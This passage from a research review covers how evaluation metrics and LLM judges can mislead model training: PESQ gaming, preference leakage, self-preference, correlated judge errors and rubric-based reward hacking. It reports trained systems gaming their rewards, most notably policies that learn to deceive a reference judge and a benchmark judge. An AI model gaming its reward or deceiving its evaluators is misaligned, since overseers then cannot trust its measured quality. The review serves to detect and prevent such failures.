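Another version, trained to raise PESQ while distorting the signal as much as possible, learned to add a loud click at the start of a recording. PESQ first adjusts both recordings to the same loudness, and the click throws off that adjustment so much that the remaining noise is measured as slight. The click doesn't lower the score because a later step multiplies the first instant of sound by zero. The researchers then put a click at the start of each noisy file without using the network. This raised PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, enough for fourth place on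 a public leaderboard at the time.

Nobody would release a system like that, and developers normally combine PESQ with other training objectives. de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, tested whether combining objectives makes it safe to train on PESQ. They took three versions of an existing system, each trained with a different weight on PESQ, and asked 12 audio experts to choose between two recordings at a time. They used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into strengths that add up to 1.

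| Weight of PESQ in training | PESQ | POLQA | Strength with listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 4.32 | 0.534 |
| Medium | 3.56 (shared) | 4.40 | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 (shared) | 4.22 | 0.095 |

PESQ ranked the three versions in the opposite order to the listeners. The strengths imply that listeners would choose the version without PESQ over the medium one 59% of the time, and over the high one 85% of the time. The medium version came close to the version without PESQ on recordings like those used in training, but fell further behind on unfamiliar ones. In a second system, which used a different method of training on PESQ, listeners again preferred the version trained without it. On unfamiliar recordings, that version also scored higher on PESQ itself, with 2.21 compared with 2.16.

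Papers on speech enhancement often report CSIG, CBAK and COVL alongside PESQ. Each of these metrics is a weighted sum that includes PESQ, so they are not independent evidence. In this experiment, PESQ accounted for 59% of the variation in CSIG, 69% in CBAK and 91% in COVL. The version that listeners liked least had the best PESQ, CSIG and COVL scores.

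## Language-model judges related to the source of the training data

A language-model judge can favour a model even if nobody trained that model on the judge's scores. Developers often use the same few strong language models to write training answers and to grade the results. A model trained on GPT-4o's answers may therefore write in a way that GPT-4o rates highly. Using a different judge should help, but it isn't clear how different the judge has to be.

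### How pairwise judging works

AlpacaEval, described earlier, uses pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two answers to a question and picks the better one. Arena-Hard works the same way but has 500 harder questions and allows ties. Both normally use a GPT-4 model as the judge.

The order in which a judge sees two answers can strongly affect its verdict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used judges from four families of open models and found that swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Researchers therefore often show judges each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

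### The preference leakage experiment

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favours models trained on its own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers, producing three students from each. They started from base models because the assistant versions might already have learned from another company's model. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the students against each other.

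These are the verdicts on AlpacaEval for two versions of Mistral-7B.

| Judge | Wins for GPT-4o's student | Wins for Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge ranks its own student first, so a paper that used only one judge could report either student as better, depending on which judge it used. A difference in the students' quality can't explain the disagreement, because both judges compared the same two students.

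The preference leakage score turns this disagreement into one number. For each student, it is

(win rate from the student's own teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95%, so its figure is (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95, or 19.9%. The figure for Gemini's student is (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05, or 16.9%. The score is the average of the two, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is close to the gap between the win rates the two judges give the same student, which here is 18.3 points.

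| Student | Teachers and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% |

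The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama show that using the same model as teacher and judge doesn't always distort a comparison. Either judge could still be biased, though, because the score only measures disagreement. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrated the same student, the score would still be zero.

Every large score in the table involves Gemini, but a score doesn't show which judge in the pair is responsible. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Compared with these human verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. The problem also appeared without Gemini. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was added as a fourth teacher and judge, its pairing with GPT-4o gave average scores of 10.4% and 11.7% for the two students, while its pairing with Llama again gave scores near zero.

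The exact figures depend on the judge's instructions. Rewording the Arena-Hard prompt raised the Mistral score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

### How close the relationship has to be

Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, using Mistral-7B students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. The scores are averages over the two tests.

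| Relationship between the data generator and the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers, and reused the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers, and used new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

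The bias was almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model. A developer could therefore gain an advantage by training on answers from an open model that had learned from the judge, even if that link wasn't visible. The low score for different series is encouraging, but the judges in that test were also older and weaker. A judge with less consistent preferences would produce a smaller score whatever its relationship to the generator.

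The score also rose with the share of related answers in the training data. Li and colleagues tested this by mixing the synthetic answers with human-written ones or with answers from many other models, keeping the total at 30,000. They found no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

Smaller students tended to have higher scores. In the Llama 3 family, the average score fell from 26.8% for the 1-billion-parameter student to 23.4% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The pattern was less regular for Qwen2.5, where the 3-billion-parameter student had the highest score, 35.4%, and the 14-billion-parameter one scored 27.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting.

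The largest differences came from the way the student learned:

- **Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers** gave an average score of 23.6%.
- **Preference optimisation** gave 5.2%. Here the student first learned from human-written answers, then produced pairs of answers for the teacher to compare, and learned from those verdicts.
- **Examples in the prompt** gave −2.7%. The student saw four of the teacher's answers at test time and had no training on them.

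A comparison between fine-tuning and preference optimisation may be unfair even if both use the same teacher, because a judge related to that teacher may favour the fine-tuned model more.

### Why the bias occurs and how well corrections work

The judges did not seem to recognise their own students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked them to, their accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the teachers' influence.

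Those traces were partly stylistic. Another model rewrote the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the content. For the GPT and Gemini pair, removing stylistic features cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. The bias was smaller on mathematical questions than on writing or programming questions.

Li and colleagues tested corrections on comparisons that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured how often the judge wrongly chose the related model's answer, minus how often it wrongly rejected that answer.

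| Correction | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Having the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text before judging | 18.7 |
| Subtracting one overall bias estimate | 20.7 |
| Subtracting a bias estimate from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Only the last method made a large difference, and it needs a separate set of similar comparisons to estimate the bias. Paraphrasing did not help here, although removing style had halved the leakage score in the other experiment. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

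Public rankings provide weaker evidence. AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 positions higher than LMArena's human votes did, and ranked GPT-4 one position higher. With so few models, these differences could be due to chance.

### Gains from AI feedback

A judge related to the source of the training data can complicate a comparison of training methods, as an earlier dispute about AI feedback shows. In 2023, many developers trained chatbots by fine-tuning a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then applying preference optimisation, with GPT-4 choosing the better of two answers. The second stage raised win rates considerably, and developers credited the AI feedback.

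Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected that the first stage had simply used a weak teacher. They trained several base models in different ways on the same prompts. Feedback from GPT-4 improved models that had learned from GPT-3.5, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, without a feedback stage, did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback stage brought little or no improvement over fine-tuning alone. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

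Sharma and colleagues judged AlpacaEval win rates with the same model and prompt they had used to generate the feedback. They reasoned that this should favour the feedback method, which trains directly on the judge's preferences, so they found it even more surprising that fine-tuning performed about as well.

The later results on preference leakage weaken that argument. The fine-tuned model had also learned from the judge, by training on its answers instead of its verdicts, and this form of training caused the most leakage in the experiments by Li and colleagues. GPT-4 may therefore have favoured the fine-tuned model. The finding that a weak teacher exaggerates the value of feedback is still plausible, but the experiment can't establish which method produces the better chatbot. Establishing that would require human raters or a judge unrelated to GPT-4 and Claude.

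### Telling bias apart from better answers

A judge may also prefer models related to it because they give better answers. If GPT-4o is the strongest model available, models trained on its outputs may well be better than those trained on other models' outputs, and a good judge should prefer them. Counting how often a judge chooses related models is therefore not enough to show that it is biased.

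Awuni and colleagues separated the two by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. Judges from Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi compared answers from all four families, but no model graded its own output. The table shows the share of support that each family's answers received.

| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
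| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, while the other judges gave them 42.1%, so the Yi judge overrated its own family by 7.6 points. Its scores alone don't reveal this bias, because it gave the other families' answers about the same support as Yi's. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, which was also 7.6 points more than the other judges gave them. Its support was higher than the Yi judge's because Qwen's answers were stronger. Across the judges, the overrating ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The average, 6.7 points, is large compared with the gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten, which were typically about 1 point.

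Awuni and colleagues also added human verdicts on some of the pairs to their statistical model, and the preference for the judge's own family did not shrink. However, the human raters agreed with each other on only two thirds of the pairs, so this check could have missed small differences in quality.

Much of the preference may arise because judges favor predictable text, meaning text to which they assign a high probability. Answers from a judge's own family were more predictable to it, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) had already found that judges overrate predictable text whether or not they wrote it. A preference for predictable text would also explain why students inherit an advantage, since training on a model's answers teaches them to write text that is predictable to that model.

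Questions with known answers offer another way to separate bias from quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models compare their own answers to mathematics, knowledge and programming questions with other models' answers. They looked at cases where exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on MATH500, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

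A judge may favour its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem and so can't recognise anyone's mistake, rather than because it prefers its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced each judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Most judges favoured the substitute nearly as often, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after subtracting this baseline. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no remaining bias, while Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points, though on only 50 questions.

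That result makes self-preference a poor explanation, but the judge's scores are still inaccurate because it gives the other model points for wrong answers.

Some recent evaluations have found little effect from related judges. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, used a panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Replacing the judge from the tested model's own company with DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed the share of behaviour rated safe by at most 2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The other two judges stayed the same, which limited how much the results could change. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points when grading against medical checklists, but Llama models showed no strong preference.

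The effect can also be large for a related model and negligible for the others. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks models by how well they judge conversations that another model has generated. Switching the generator from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 moved GPT-5.5 from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 from eleventh to third. The other models hardly moved. A related judge may thus be acceptable for comparing two models that are equally distant from it, but not for a comparison that includes a model related to it.

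### Errors that models from different companies share

Using a judge from another company avoids an obvious relationship to the source of the training data, but it doesn't remove the shared errors described earlier. If GPT-4o and Claude both overrate confident answers, a student model that learned to answer confidently from GPT-4o will also get inflated scores from Claude.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how similar two models are with a statistic called CAPA:

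CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that both models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would do so. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, both would be right 49% of the time and both would pick the same wrong option 3% of the time, so expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would.

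This similarity can reverse a ranking. Without access to the correct answers, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%. Across the nine judges, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. The study does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

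The same study compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models improved, even between models from different developers. Another paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on the HELM leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Coming from the same company raised this figure by only about 2 percentage points, less than the increase associated with higher accuracy. On a second leaderboard, of open models, a shared company and a shared architecture each added about 7 points.

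Using several judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated judges. At the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among their GPT, Claude and Grok judges, the three are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine were worth about 2.2 judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, which made 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6.

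Hard questions alone could produce such correlations, because every judge is more likely to fail on them. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among leading models stayed almost the same on one dataset and fell only slightly on another.

Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence. Six leading commercial models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone were more accurate, at 93.3%.

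## Models trained on rubrics and graded by a second judge

Researchers who distrust a training judge usually grade the finished model with a second judge, preferably a stronger model from another company. Studies of rubric-based training test this precaution well because several groups scored the same models with both judges throughout training. The second judge often caught false gains, but it missed those that came from the rubric, and in one experiment training produced a model whose answers fooled it.

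### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and a judge marks every criterion as met or unmet. In the formula that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use, a negative weight marks something the answer should avoid:

reward = (weight of wanted criteria met + weight of unwanted criteria avoided) / total weight

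The signs of the weights are ignored when adding them up. Suppose someone asks why their knee hurts after running, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The answer explains when to see a doctor (weight 5).
- The answer names two common causes (weight 3).
- The answer recommends an unsafe dose of painkillers (weight −2).

An answer that earns 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 0 for naming only one of two causes, and 2 for leaving out painkillers scores 7/10, or 0.7. If the judge mistakenly counts the one cause as two, the same answer scores 1.0, and the policy gets no extra reward for adding the second cause.

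*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller gain from training when a second judge graded the results. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the reward, and when it also graded the results, the number of perfect scores on 81 prompts rose from 21 to 30 after training. When GPT-5.4-mini graded instead, the number rose from 25 to 26. GPT-5.4-mini graded newly generated answers, so some of the difference may be chance.

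### A weak and a strong training judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. They trained on each set once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers but supplied no rewards. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's came from the judges.

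Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, most of the medical model's apparent gains late in training were false by the panel's standard, though its earlier gains were partly real. The panel's score for the model rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. False credits grew in the same way for policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

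Training with the strong judge also gave better results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The untrained model scored 0.214. The model trained with the weak judge rose to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

However, some of the panel's rejections in that 15 to 21% may be its own errors rather than the strong judge's, because GPT-OSS-120B agreed with medical experts about as well as the panel did. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with the experts on about 3,200 criteria from a separate set of answers. On macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal importance, the panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5, GPT-OSS-120B 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3.

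The two training judges also made similar kinds of mistakes, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, credited points that the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Both judges come from OpenAI, so judges from other companies may make different mistakes.

### The same judges without the rubric

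A stronger judge can correct mistakes in applying a rubric, but not mistakes in the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. They had the reference panel of three judges compare its answers with the untrained model's, first with the rubric and then without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

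The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubric. Training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63 but lowered factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

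Whatever the rubric leaves out is part of the error E in the equation M = Q + E. This part stays the same whichever model applies the rubric, so using a new judge does not make the measure independent of the training objective.

Judging without a rubric also favours some kinds of answers over others. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the judges to rate conciseness and relevance separately, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These are reasonable standards for medical advice, but they favour the untrained model's shorter answers. The reversal was also smaller on HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, with the overall rating falling only from 4.64 to 4.41.

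Some qualities may be hard to put in a checklist. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares rubric scores with side-by-side judgments of legal work. It suggests that experienced lawyers recognise persuasive force and strategic judgment but struggle to list them in advance. It also notes that a rubric, unlike a bare preference, can show why one piece of work is better.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) later found a similar reversal without changing the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded medical answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The detailed criteria are specific to each conversation and resemble those used in training. The consensus criteria come from physicians and assess whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

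| Model | Detailed criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric, the paper's method, sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Under a weighted sum, an answer that omits the emergency referral can make up the lost points with easy reminders, such as advice to drink water. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them raised the consensus score from 26.0 to 34.9. Making the answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1, so length was not the main cause of the gain.

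ProRubric beats ordinary rubric training on both sets of criteria, but whether either kind of training improved the original model depends on which set the judge uses.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges also compared the trained and untrained models without a rubric. These are the percentages of comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum.

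| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and overwhelmingly preferred the trained one in writing, so rubric training does not always make answers worse. In science, the judges reached almost opposite conclusions.

### When the two judges' scores move apart

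In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model on the hardest part of HealthBench, whose questions were outside the training data. Claude cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is why developers rarely use such a judge for every reward.

Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The pattern resembles the earlier curves for reward models.

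Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge cannot explain this. If GPT-4o-mini always gave 40 points more than Claude, then when Claude's score fell from 31 to 28, GPT-4o-mini's would fall from 71 to 68. A fixed bias keeps the two curves parallel, so if one rises while the other falls, the error of at least one judge must have changed during training.

The argument doesn't show which judge's error changed. Also, "fixed" here means the same number of points for every answer. A constant dislike of long answers isn't fixed in this sense, because the judge deducts more points as answers get longer. Claude's score could therefore fall even if quality held steady. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point to other evidence of a real decline. Late in training, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question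 ran to the maximum length.

### Removing criteria at random

Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. All answers to a prompt in that step are scored on the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion gets no reward when that criterion is removed.

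Yang and colleagues offer an intuition, not an established explanation, for why dropout might work. Suppose one answer leads the others by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a less reliable signal from an answer that depends on one criterion.

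The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Share of criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best medical score. Its main benefit was that scores fell less after their peak, especially in science. On the medical training questions, the average reward was 98.0% without dropout and 97.6% with dropout that removed half the criteria. As in the *RAVEC* experiment, the method with the highest training reward was not the best on new questions.

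Most of these results come from a single run. Yang and colleagues repeated one setting, a 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped. Its late score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, while the model without dropout scored 23.2. Because the gain in the first run disappeared in the second, the 2-point medical gain at 8 billion parameters could also be chance, though the 7-point gain in science is less likely to be.

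Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tested dropout as a rival to their own method. They trained Qwen3-4B with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and their tests included GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Late in training, the model without dropout averaged 40.7%, compared with 43.9% and 45.0% for the two dropout versions. This supports Yang and colleagues' result without relying on a judge's opinion of the answers, and it comes from researchers who had no incentive to favor dropout.

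Xia and colleagues' own method scored 49.7%. It compares answers separately on each broad quality, such as accuracy or style, and weights them all equally. They developed it after noticing that scores on conciseness criteria fell during ordinary training while the total rubric score rose. That loss would also be invisible in the results of a reference judge that reports only a total.

### Biases planted in the judge

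In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has, so Wang and colleagues introduced a known one. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format, and they separately tracked the score without the bonus.

They trained Qwen3-4B in eight combinations of feature and dataset. In six of them, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the total score rose while the score without the bonus fell or levelled off. The rule for the bonus never changed, so the gap grew because the policy showed the feature more often. The two scores can therefore diverge even when the judge's preference stays fixed.

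The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It started earlier for features that good answers already tended to have, because training reinforced those features and good answers together. A comparison that stopped at step 100 would have shown exploitation in only two of the six cases.

Wang and colleagues then ran other tests on the models. The table shows results for models trained to follow instructions. IFBench tests whether models follow verifiable instructions, and a language-model judge grades the responses in Arena-Hard.

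| Training judge | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bias towards particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bias towards self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Bias towards a format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The model trained to praise itself had the worst IFBench score and the best Arena-Hard score. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may share some of the planted preferences. However, a model trained to praise itself on medical questions did worse on Arena-Hard than its unbiased counterpart.

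### A reference judge that the policy deceives

In most of these experiments, the reference judge at least detected a problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They had GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judge, score a large set of answers, then used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. These smaller judges supplied the rewards for several policies.

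Some of the small judges were trained only to give a score, while others were trained to reason before scoring. The main version of the reasoning judges was also trained on the reference judge's written reasoning. The table shows how closely four of the judges agreed with the reference judge on ordinary answers (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened to the policies they were used to train.

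| Training judge | Agreement | Did the reference judge score the policies highly at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with rubrics written by the reference judge | 89.7 | No |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned without the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | No |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned from the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

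All four judges eventually gave their policies high scores. In the first three cases, the reference judge's lower scores showed that these high scores were misleading. In the fourth, both judges' scores rose, which is normally a sign of real improvement, but Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to deceive the reference judge. Rewriting that judge's instructions did not solve the problem.

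The deception also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that uses different prompts and compares answers in pairs, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. One policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A version trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3.

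This result is partly due to the judges being related. The policies achieved high reference scores only when their training judge had learned from the reference judge's reasoning. But GPT-4.1 was not used to train any of the judges, and it still overrated the policies' outputs. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have overrated them too. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard than the one that started from Llama.

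Agreement on ordinary answers poorly predicted which judges were safe to train on. Training on the judge with the highest agreement in the table still produced policies that exploited its errors. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) likewise found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not predict exploitation, and that policies exploited the more accurate of two judges more often.

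### Ranking training methods by a reference judge

Suppose researchers used Liu and colleagues' setup to compare training with and without a reasoning judge. The policy trained with the reasoning judge would clearly win on the reference scores, and Arena-Hard results would seem to confirm the win. The researchers would have to read the outputs to learn that they had deceived both evaluators.

A fall in the reference score while the training score rises is more informative than a rise in both, because it shows that at least one judge's error has changed. A rise in both could mean that the model has improved, that it exploits an error the judges share, or that it satisfies a rubric that omits something important.

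A lead on the reference score is more convincing when the competing methods use the same training judge and rubrics, as in Yang and colleagues' comparison, because no method's training judge is then closer to the reference judge than another's. One method may still exploit the errors the two judges share more than another does, as the different rates of decline with and without dropout suggest.

The result can also depend on when training stops. In medicine, Claude scored the 50% dropout version 2 points higher over steps 400 to 600, but only 0.3 points higher when comparing each method at its peak. Using Claude's scores to pick each method's peak would also make Claude part of the selection, much like best-of-n selection among versions of a model. *Autorubric* has this problem because it compared the validation scores of ten versions and then chose the one from step 25, which had the highest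 score. A fairer test would use one set of questions to choose the version and a different set, with a different judge, to compare the methods.

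## Independent checks: human ratings, unrelated metrics and separate audits

Changing the judge helps only if the new judge's errors are unrelated to every method's training. Even judges from competing companies share many errors. Researchers can also ask people to rate the outputs, use a metric that works differently, or audit the models in situations unlike those in training. These checks can fail too, often because they are still linked to the training objective in some way.

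### Collecting human ratings

Raters usually see two outputs for the same prompt, in random order and without the models' names, and pick the better one. They may still recognise a method that has a distinctive style, such as headings in every answer. Researchers can check for this by asking raters which output they think came from the new method. If raters guess correctly much more than half the time, their opinion of the method could affect the ratings.

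The raters should not be the people whose choices trained the reward model. If an annotator likes long answers, a policy trained on that annotator's choices will write long answers, and the annotator will rate them highly. Using new raters removes the effect of individual tastes, but not of tastes that the old and new raters share. Testing a model on Arena after training it on Arena votes has this weakness. Reusing the rating instructions causes a similar problem. If both groups follow instructions to reward thorough answers, the second group will favour the method that learned thoroughness from the first.

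Small differences need many ratings. If p is the true win rate, the number of comparisons needed to distinguish it from 50% is about

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
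| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

With 100 comparisons, a study can reliably detect only a win rate of about 64% or more. If it finds no significant difference, one method could still be noticeably better.

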